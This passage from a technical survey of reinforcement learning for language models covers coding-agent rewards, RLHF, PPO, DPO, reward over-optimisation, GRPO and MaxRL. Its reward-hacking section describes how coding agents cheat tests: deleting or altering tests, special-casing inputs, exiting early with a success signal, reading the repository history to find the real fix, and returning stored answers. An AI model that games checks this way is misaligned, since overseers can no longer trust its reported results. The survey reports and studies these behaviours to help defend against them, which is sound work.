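| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (*SWE-Master*) | Stronger models | 57.8% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B (*SWE-Master*) | Stronger models | 27.6% | 33.4% |

The 18.5-point gain in the first row comes partly from a weak starting point, since the supervised stage was a single pass over the model's own successes. The last stage of reinforcement learning also doubled the model's text limit, and the model had reached 35.7% before that change. Neither study gave supervised training the extra computation that reinforcement learning used, so the gains come from more training as well as from a different objective.

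*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) isolates the effect of the reward more cleanly. Its supervised model solved 35.2% of 270 held-out tasks. GRPO training from that model reached 39.6% with a reward for correctness, and 43.0% when the reward also credited the agent's own verification work. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also uses a supplementary reward, for how the agent goes about its work, which raised Qwen3-14B from 32.1% to 34.7%.

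Coverage did not shrink in these experiments. In Golubev and colleagues' work, pass@10 rose from 43.0% to 58.4% during reinforcement learning. Ten attempts is a weak test, though, because base models in mathematics often caught up with the reinforcement-trained models only after tens or hundreds of attempts. There is a hint of the same convergence in *SWE-Master*, where the supervised 32-billion-parameter agent solved 70.2% of the tasks and the one with reinforcement learning solved 70.8% when a separate model picked the best of eight patches.

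A supervised stage is not always necessary. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) used reinforcement learning alone to raise Qwen3-32B's score to 42.2%, from 23.0% as reported by Golubev and colleagues. But when *ExecCritic* (2026) trained an agent to write tests that expose a bug, the reward stayed low and erratic if reinforcement learning started from the base model. The base model often produced invalid submissions, so whole groups earned zero. When reinforcement learning followed supervised training, the reward rose steadily.

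Training on long runs also requires a rule for rewarding runs that end without a submission. In *SWE-Master*, about 20% of early runs used up their budget before submitting anything, often because the agent kept writing and rewriting its own tests. These runs all received zero reward, although 24.3% of them had already fixed the bug, and training eventually collapsed. To fix this, *SWE-Master* submitted whatever the agent had and gave half the reward if it passed. *VerlTool* (2025) instead leaves such runs out of the update. Golubev and colleagues warn against this because many overlong runs are repetitive loops, and a model that is never trained on failed loops doesn't learn to avoid them.

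### Speed as the reward

With correctness as the goal, one can at least imagine a reference program for every task. With speed, the goal may be a program faster than any that exists, and imitating known programs cannot express that. The main test case has been CUDA kernels, the small programs that do the heavy computation on graphics processors. *daVinci-kernel* (2026) uses the reward

R = C × (1 + speedup + share of the running time spent in the model's own code)

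where C is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. A correct program that doubles the speed, with 60% of the running time in newly written code, earns 1 + 2 + 0.6 = 3.6.

This reward has a problem similar to the brute-force one. A program that calls the original code has a speedup of 1 and earns 2. If a serious attempt at optimization has a 50% chance of earning 3.6 and otherwise breaks the program and earns 0, its expected reward is only 1.8. *daVinci-kernel* describes such "lazy optimization" as a common failure, in which the model keeps the original implementation or changes parts that don't affect the running time. The last term in the formula favours work on the parts that do affect it.

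*CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that REINFORCE, PPO and its variant GRPO all did poorly at this task. It attributes this to how these methods reduce each program to a single number that weights the loss, and it trains by contrasting programs instead. It also finds that the five random inputs used in earlier work were too few to show that a fast program is still correct.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

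A limited set of tests allows reward hacking, the counterpart of the spurious programs in database training. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists the familiar forms in repository tasks: altering or deleting tests, treating the test inputs as special cases, and exiting early with a success signal. An agent may also look up the real fix, because many environments contain a full copy of the project that has only been reset to an earlier date. To prevent this, *SWE-Master* blocks two commands that display a project's history. *What Broke & Why* recommends a command filter to stop agents from sabotaging the test setup.

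Some published training data already contains wrong patches that pass their tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined the runs used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. Every patch in those runs had passed its tests. When Rajan ran 873 of them alongside the original fixes, 19.4% gave a different result on a case described in the bug report. Many differences were harmless, such as a change in ordering, but a reviewing model labelled 6.9% of the patches wrong. With a second model's verdicts, the range was 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked the labels. One wrong patch skipped the exact item the test checked. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a stored table.

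SWE-agent-LM was trained on these runs with supervised fine-tuning. The problem affects this method as well as policy gradients, because filtering runs by their test results lets the same wrong patches through.

The number of tasks a model can cheat on depends on the model. Rajan asked models to write incorrect patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and counted the tasks on which they succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%. Tests that are adequate at the start of training may therefore become inadequate as the policy improves.

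*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave versions of gpt-oss-20b extra training in values or rules, followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that were open to hacking. The extra training did not prevent hacking in the evaluation, which used tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only a hack can pass. At least the cruder hacks are easy to recognise. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), a manual check of 400 submissions flagged by an automatic rule found that all 400 were real hacks.

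Better tests help more, if someone checks them too. For 290 of 324 wrong patches in the agent's training data, Rajan produced a test that rejects the patch and accepts the original fix. But in another part of the audit, a language model wrote new tests, and 61.9% of them rejected the correct fix. Using those tests as a reward would have penalized correct answers. Rajan also cites work in which one model attacked the tests and another repaired them. This cut Claude Opus 5's rate of successful cheating on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%.

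The benefit of stricter tests to the trained model is less clear. Among the studies that Rajan reviews, one reports gains from training with stronger tests, while a controlled GRPO experiment on simple problems found that leaky tests changed held-out accuracy by only 0.20 points. The stricter rewards for database queries had a similarly uncertain effect.

### The cost and noise of execution

A test-based reward requires running each sample as well as generating it. In 2023, Liu and colleagues used eight GPUs to update a small model and 24 more to generate its samples. Repository tasks also require setting up each project in a packaged environment with the software it depends on. *SWE-Master* spread about 13,000 of these environments over many machines. In *VerlTool*, the main bottleneck was reading them from disk at start-up, and each run had a 20-minute limit. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder trained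 in 20,000 environments at once, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

*SWE-World* (2026) tries to avoid running the tests by using a model that predicts their results. In *SWE-Master*'s evaluation, the predictions matched the real outcome for roughly three quarters of the runs. *SWE-Master* used the predictions to choose between finished patches but still trained its agents on real test results.

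Some tests also give different results for the same program, usually because they call an outside service or depend on rounding. Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times and removed the tasks whose results varied. Fifty runs have a 99.5% chance of detecting a test that fails at random 10% of the time, but only a 39% chance of detecting one that fails 1% of the time.

Random failures do less harm than incomplete tests. They affect correct programs regardless of how the model wrote them, so they make the gradient weaker and noisier but don't favour any particular program on average. An incomplete test rewards the same wrong programs every time, and drawing more samples reinforces them. Tests also often reject correct programs. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them reject correct solutions.

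The software around the tests can also cause problems. *SWE-Master* excludes runs whose environment failed to start, since the model did not cause the failure. Golubev and colleagues upgraded their text-generation program midway through training, and the new version left out unlikely tokens when sampling. Scores improved at first, then fell within five to ten iterations. The importance ratios were still calculated as if the samples came from the model's full distribution, so the supposedly small correction for off-policy samples was wrong. Performance recovered after they restored unrestricted sampling.

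## Rewards learned from human preferences

A program can check whether a query returns the right rows or a patch passes its tests, but developers need people to judge whether a summary covers what matters or whether advice is useful. Raters usually compare two outputs for the same input and pick the better one, because consistent absolute scores are hard to collect. Reinforcement learning needs scores for far more samples than people could read during training, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices and use its output as the reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT.

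### Turning comparisons into scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, which gives a probability for every token, with one that outputs a single number r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, turns two such scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first output:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

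Scores of 2 and 1 predict that 73% of raters will prefer the first output. Scores of 12 and 11 predict the same, since only the difference counts. If raters preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The reward model thus learns by maximum likelihood from a fixed set of choices.

RLHF uses only the reward model's score, in a policy gradient, much as it would use a score from a compiler or a database. The reward model is a neural network, so its score has a derivative with respect to the numbers that represent each input token. But the policy samples those tokens at random, and backpropagation can't continue through the sampling step.

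### The KL penalty and the best possible policy

A reward model learns only from the outputs that raters compared, and its scores for very different text may mean little. Developers therefore add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning:

objective = E[r(x, y)] − β E[log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))], with y drawn from π

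The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. In practice, one can subtract β times each sample's log-ratio from its reward and use the policy gradient as before. The log-ratio depends on θ, which adds a term to the gradient, but that term averages to zero, as a baseline's does.

The exact solution is the reweighted distribution that Li and Liu described:

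π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all outputs and makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy.

If the reference model gives a good answer (reward 1) 20% of the time and a bad answer (reward 0) the rest of the time, the best policy, π*, gives the good answer 40% of the time with β = 1 and 97% of the time with β = 0.2. For real text, nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible output, so the policy has to approach π* through training.

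### PPO's clipped objective

Early RLHF systems mostly used proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. Since generating text is slow, PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples. After the first step the samples are off-policy, so PPO weights each token by its importance ratio ρ. For a token with advantage A, PPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

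| Ratio ρ | Advantage A | ρA | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 1.3 | −1 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Becomes less likely |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Becomes more likely |
| 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

In the top row, the token has a positive advantage and its probability has already risen by 30%. The objective is capped at 1.2 and would not change if the ratio rose slightly, so the gradient is zero. In the second row, the probability has also risen, but the advantage is negative, so the gradient is nonzero and lowers the probability. Clipping therefore blocks an update only when it would move a token's probability further in a direction it has already moved too far.

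The limit isn't strict, since updates for other tokens change the same parameters and can push the ratio past 1.3. It also applies only to movement since the latest batch, so a policy can still drift far from the reference model in many small steps. The KL penalty is meant to limit this drift.

PPO also trains a value network, which predicts the final reward from each partial output and so gives every token its own baseline. Lambert notes that PPO therefore uses four networks: the policy, the reward model, the reference model and the value network. REINFORCE with a simple average as its baseline saves memory because it doesn't need the value network.

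### DPO: the same optimum from fixed pairs

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues showed how to do without both the reward model and the sampling. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rests on a rearrangement that Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, set out step by step. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

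r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, so the incalculable Z(x) cancels. Putting the trainable policy π in place of π* then gives a loss that contains only probabilities of known outputs:

loss = −log σ(β log (π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log (π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)))

The gradient pushes the probability of the preferred output up and that of the rejected output down. Both terms have weight β(1 − p), where p is the probability that the current policy implies for the rater's choice, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly with confidence have little effect.

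Suppose β is 0.1 and both outputs have 100 tokens. To reach p = 0.9, the policy has to shift the log-ratio between the two outputs by 22, which changes the ratio by a factor of several billion. Spread evenly over the 200 tokens, this shift changes each token's probability by only about 11%.

Raising the probability of the preferred output and lowering that of the rejected one change the same parameters, so the two updates can interfere with each other. The loss depends only on how likely the preferred output is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even while both become less likely, as long as the rejected output's probability falls proportionally more. The lost probability then goes to outputs that raters never compared.

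With unlimited data and a policy flexible enough to represent π*, DPO and RLHF reach the same optimum. DPO minimizes a supervised loss on off-policy pairs, which takes much less computation than RLHF.

### Why should new samples help?

In practice, methods that sample from the model and score the samples with a reward model have usually beaten DPO on fixed pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is odd, because the reward model learns about human preferences only from the pairs that DPO also uses. Information theory rules out gaining information by processing data, so the reward model can lose information from the pairs but not add any, and samples from the policy add none. The paper also proves that the two methods give the same policy if optimisation is exact and the reward models and policies can express the same set of reward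 functions.

The experiments compared offline and online training while keeping everything else as equal as possible. Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarise forum posts. Offline training applied DPO to the human comparisons. Online training applied the same loss, with the same settings, to new pairs. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and the worst to form a pair. The reward model had the same starting point, size and training data as the offline policy. The policy wrote all its summaries before the update began, so only the first step was strictly on-policy.

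With GPT-4o as the judge, online training beat offline training by 10 to 12 percentage points. The gap stayed about the same when Swamy and colleagues used smaller fractions of the human data. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the fixed pairs did.

### Testing the rival explanations

One possible explanation for the advantage of on-policy training is that a model learns more from its own samples. Tang and colleagues reached this view in 2024 after rejecting other explanations. Swamy and colleagues object that nobody has explained how this would work when the labels come from a reward model trained on the fixed preference pairs. In principle, one could compute the best policy for that reward model without sampling. They support this objection with theoretical argument only, and on-policy samples could still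 help in practice, because a reward model can score the current model's typical mistakes, which the fixed pairs may not include.

DPO may also fail to keep the policy near the reference model on outputs that the fixed pairs don't cover. In earlier studies, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and in the summarisation experiments both kinds of training used the same regularisation.

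Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of posts used for online training, and the win rate barely changed. This is evidence against the hypothesis that redundant data helps by making a good policy easier to find, even though the existing data already determines which policy is best. If the hypothesis were true, more generated pairs should have helped further.

The human comparisons covered summaries from many systems, so online training might have done better simply because reward models make better use of varied data. A further experiment tested this by replacing the comparisons with a narrow dataset, in which every summary came from the supervised model and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online training still improved on offline DPO.

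The most promising hypothesis concerned generalisation. An earlier study had found that reward models are more accurate than DPO policies on text unlike their training data. Swamy and colleagues found the same difference on held-out comparisons similar to the training data. Accuracy fell when the reward had to be a sum of token log-probabilities, as in DPO, and fell again when the formula included the reference model. The more accurate type of model was also better at picking the best of many new summaries. These results show that a separate reward model learns preferences better than a policy does, but they don't explain why.

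### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a rule for judging outputs is often simpler than a rule for producing them. In a maze, for example, checking that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than knowing the right direction at every junction. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model can learn a good rule from data too sparse to teach the policy directly. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

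One piece of evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking summaries as one the policy's size. The explanation also implies that online training should lose its advantage when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first limited summaries to two words, so that writing one involved hardly any planning. Online training then added about 1 point to the offline policy's win rate. In the second test, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L. Scoring a summary by this metric requires knowing the human reference, and anyone who knows the reference can copy it. Online training added nothing in this test, although a second pass of offline DPO still produced a slight gain.

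Neither test distinguishes this explanation from others. Two-word outputs leave almost no room for exposure bias, so the gap should also be smaller if online training's advantage comes from learning on the model's own samples. The ROUGE-L summaries were of normal length, which avoids that problem. But a reward model that cannot see the references will score summaries inaccurately, and inaccurate scores would hurt online training whatever the reason for its usual advantage.

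### Later tests of the explanation

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute the idea that DPO policies judge responses poorly because they must also learn to generate them. They tested a problem whose solutions are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. The task is to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. When they used its log-probabilities as a reward, as DPO does, the model picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. Yet it could not generate a single correct route.

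Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how each kind of reward depends on wording. A separate reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole text, and sentences with similar meanings have similar representations. A DPO reward is a sum over particular tokens, so raising it for one sentence can lower it for a paraphrase. In one test, models learned to prefer answers that agreed with a statement. When the answers were paraphrased, the separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the DPO-style rewards were right about 2% of the time. When the subject changed instead, for example from chat in training to code in testing, DPO-style rewards did as well or better. These experiments measured how well models rank answers, not the quality of policies trained with them. The results are evidence against one explanation of why DPO learns preferences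 less well, but they are consistent with Swamy and colleagues' finding that it does.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, formalize the claim that a policy is harder to learn than a reward model. A reward model only has to score the finished text. In DPO, the probability of each token must also reflect how well the text is likely to continue after it, which depends on the reference model as well as the reward, so a simple reward can become complicated to represent. They constructed a two-token task in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, and DPO's error in proportion to d/n. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, that is 69/n against 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

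But DPO sometimes outperforms RLHF. Shi and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the policy is too limited to represent the optimum, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF if only the reward model is too limited. In small tests with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model.

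Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of the reward model from the effect of new samples. Using a large reward model in place of human raters, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with offline DPO, with three rounds of online DPO, and with an offline method that trains a reward model on the fixed pairs and uses its predicted probabilities as softer targets for DPO. Each win rate below is the average of two comparisons, one against the starting model's answers and one against the preferred answers in the data.

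| Training | Win rate | With 30% of labels flipped | With 45% flipped | Hours (no flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 |
| Offline, with the reward model's probabilities | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 |
| Online DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 |

With clean labels, using the reward model's probabilities closed half of the 9.4-point gap without any new samples. The method remained 4.7 points behind online DPO, although the paper's abstract calls the two comparable. The remaining gap may reflect a real benefit of new samples, or information in the reward model that its scores for the old pairs don't capture.

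The columns with flipped labels show the risk of relying on a reward model. When nearly half of the labels were wrong, online training made the policy much worse than the model it started from, because each round trained on the reward model's errors. Performance fell far less with offline DPO.

The advantage of online training may also shrink in larger models. *Aletheia* (2026), which studied models trained to check code, found that GRPO beat DPO by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.65 points at 14 billion. Training also does not need fresh samples for every update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several studies in which DPO improved greatly when researchers collected new pairs from the updated model only once per round.

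### When the learned reward rises and quality falls

Even a reward model trained on clean labels has errors, and optimising a policy against it exploits them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more, its reward rose, and training collapsed. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is a form of reward hacking, as is writing an incorrect program that passes the tests.

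Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with six billion parameters to supply the "gold" score instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, most of which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then tracked the gold score while optimising against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

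The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 samples, and the gain falls to zero at d = 5. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

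Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation and reached its peak at about the same divergence. The KL penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

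Part of the shortfall comes from selecting on noise. If true quality and the reward model's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an output that scores 2 points above average has a true quality only 1 point above average, on average. This effect slows improvement but doesn't reverse it. A decline in true quality requires another cause, such as larger errors on the kinds of output that training favours.

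DPO has the same problem, even though it leaves out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline.

More recent work treats the rise and fall as one possibility among several. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that is wrong by the same amount everywhere does no harm, because it still ranks all outputs correctly. The paper cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which true quality can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall before it rises. The outcome depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the outputs that optimisation selects.

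Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with M comparisons and a permitted divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. Raising K above roughly log M therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify increasing K by only about 2.3.

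They tested the part of the rule about data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, so that experiment hardly distinguishes the two. Both fit far better than growth in proportion to M or the square root of M. All the tests chose among or reweighted existing samples, so it remains open whether the rule holds for trained policies and human raters.

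The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports mixed results for two remedies for over-optimisation. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. Reward models that reason before scoring are more accurate on validation data, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when a policy trains against them.

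## Mathematical answers checked automatically: GRPO and MaxRL

If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's final answer with it and return a reward of 1 or 0, so no reward model is needed. Developers have trained most open reasoning models on such rewards using GRPO, as Wolfe notes in *GRPO++*. MaxRL, introduced in 2026, makes a small change to GRPO and aims to maximize likelihood instead of expected reward.

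### Free reasoning, checked answers

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. The checker checks only the final answer, which the model usually has to put in a marked box. The pass rate p is therefore the total probability of all texts that end in the correct answer, whether the model got there by algebra, trial and error or a lucky guess. This training needs only the correct answer to each problem, whereas supervised fine-tuning would also need somebody to write the working.

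Faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer earns the full reward, as spurious programs do. Developers often remove multiple-choice questions because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Checkers also reject some correct answers. Plain string matching rejects "0.5" when the reference is "1/2", so some developers use a language model to judge whether two answers are equivalent.

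### GRPO step by step

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024. The procedure for each problem is to

1. sample a group of solutions from the current model
2. give each solution a reward r of 1 or 0
3. compute the mean r̄ and the standard deviation s of the group's rewards
4. give every token in a solution the advantage A = (r − r̄) / s
5. update the model with PPO's clipped objective.

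The group mean replaces PPO's value network. The original method includes a KL penalty, but Wolfe notes that developers of reasoning models often drop it, because a model that learns to reason at length may have to move far from its starting point.

Suppose two of eight solutions are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero.

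Without the division by s, the advantages would be 0.75 and −0.25. Dividing by s multiplies the advantages by 2.3 in this group, by 2.0 in a group with four correct solutions, and by 3.0 in a group with one or seven. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to the hardest and easiest problems.

### DeepSeek-R1

GRPO became standard after DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model released in January 2025. The company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) describes how R1-Zero skipped supervised fine-tuning and learned only from rule-based rewards for correct answers and formatting. Even without worked examples of reasoning, it began to re-examine its own solutions during training. However, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's text was hard to read and mixed languages.

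For the released model, DeepSeek alternated between the two kinds of training:

1. supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of readable reasoning
2. GRPO with rewards for accuracy, format and keeping to one language
3. supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, which combined the model's own best solutions with material on other subjects
4. reinforcement learning that added rewards based on human preferences.

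*DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT* reports that the finished model solved 79.8% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 97.3% of MATH-500 in a single attempt. Those scores reflect all four stages, so they don't measure GRPO's own contribution. R1-Zero is better evidence that rewards alone can draw out long reasoning, although its starting model had already learned from a vast amount of text.

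### Corrections to GRPO

Many groups tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results and at first fell short. Wolfe lists the usual problems with plain GRPO: noisy training, slow learning, less varied samples, and overlong solutions, especially when the answer is wrong.

The original loss also divides by the number of tokens in each solution, which is one cause of the long wrong solutions. With an advantage of −0.58, a wrong solution of 1,000 tokens gets a penalty of 0.00058 per token, while one of 4,000 tokens gets only 0.00015. A correction called Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation.

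DAPO, another widely used variant, discards groups whose rewards are all the same and samples more problems to fill the batch. It also raises the upper clipping limit so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. To handle off-policy samples, GSPO computes one importance ratio for the whole solution, while CISPO caps each token's ratio without discarding its gradient.

### The logarithm of the pass rate

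These corrections all keep the pass rate, p, as the main objective. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar and colleagues, 2026) proposed maximising log p instead, as Guu and colleagues had done for programs in 2017. The 2026 paper's contribution was to show how log p relates to pass@k and how to approximate log p with a fixed number of samples.

The gradient of log p is ∇p / p. As long as p is above zero, the geometric series gives

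1/p = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + …

Integrating both sides, with log 1 = 0, gives

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Since (1 − p)^k equals 1 − pass@k,

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Maximum likelihood thus follows a mixture of all the pass@k gradients, while training on expected reward keeps only the first. A finite group of samples cannot estimate the whole series, so MaxRL stops after T terms. The result is

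∇J_T = [(1 − (1 − p)^T) / p] ∇p

With T = 1 this is the gradient of expected reward, and as T grows it approaches the gradient of log p.

### Dividing by the number of successes

Suppose the model samples N solutions and K of them are correct. REINFORCE without a baseline adds up the log-probability gradients of the correct solutions and divides by N. MaxRL divides the same sum by K and makes no update when K is zero.

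The proof starts from the fact that the average log-probability gradient over all correct solutions, weighted by how likely the model is to write them, equals ∇log p. The K correct samples are random draws from those solutions, so the mean of their gradients is an unbiased estimate of ∇log p. But a group contains a correct sample only with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and multiplying ∇log p by this probability gives the truncated gradient with T = N. Drawing more samples makes REINFORCE less noisy without changing its objective, whereas in MaxRL it also moves the objective closer to likelihood.

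REINFORCE and MaxRL both fine-tune a model on its own correct answers and differ only in how they average over them. REINFORCE gives every correct sample the same weight, so a problem with 14 correct solutions counts seven times as much as one with two. MaxRL gives each problem the same total weight, however many correct solutions it yields.

In practice, MaxRL also subtracts the group mean, so the advantage is (r − r̄) / r̄. In the group with two correct solutions out of eight, this is 3 for each correct solution and −1 for each incorrect one. Tajwar and colleagues skip groups without a correct solution, omitting their baseline term too, and show that this lowers the order of the objective from T = N to T = N − 1.

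### How much a hard problem counts

Each objective multiplies ∇p by a weight that depends on the pass rate. For GRPO with large groups, the weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)).

| Pass rate | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL, T = 16 | Full likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 7.1 | 13.8 | 50 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A weight of 1 for every problem still favors problems with moderate pass rates over hard ones, because the slope of p is small when success is rare. If a single logit determined the pass rate, the slope would be p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.02 at p = 0.02. Training on expected reward would then push the easier problem about 13 times as strongly as the harder one. The factor is 3.6 for GRPO and 1.8 for MaxRL, while full likelihood pushes the harder problem about twice as strongly as the easier one.

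The comparison slightly favors GRPO, because its weight of 7.1 assumes a very large group. With 16 samples, GRPO's average weight at p = 0.02 is the expected standard deviation of the rewards divided by p(1 − p), or about 3.6. The practical version of MaxRL has a weight of about 13 with the same number of samples.

Unlike likelihood training, GRPO gives a high weight to problems with p = 0.98. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this weight contributes to the drop in pass@k when a dataset contains many easy problems.

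### Experiments with MaxRL

Image classification allowed a direct comparison with exact likelihood training, because a network's probability for the correct label is known. Tajwar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet, with a reward of 1 for each correct sampled label. At the start, about 0.1% of sampled labels were correct. REINFORCE made almost no progress, even with many samples per image. GRPO learned but did less well than MaxRL, which approached ordinary likelihood training with 1,024 samples or more.

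Two further tests used small language models. In one, a three-million-parameter transformer learned to find paths through mazes, with a practically unlimited supply of new mazes. In the other, the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 trained for 50 passes over the school problems in GSM8K. The table includes PKPO, which trains directly on pass@k for one chosen k, here 16. All methods used 128 samples per problem.

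| Method | Maze, pass@1 | Maze, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 48.8% |
| GRPO with a bonus for varied output | 47.2% | 54.0% | 31.1% | 51.6% |
| PKPO | 74.5% | 77.9% | 30.7% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.3% | 33.2% | 83.4% |

On GSM8K, GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about ten passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook it only after about thirty. A short training run could therefore have favoured GRPO.

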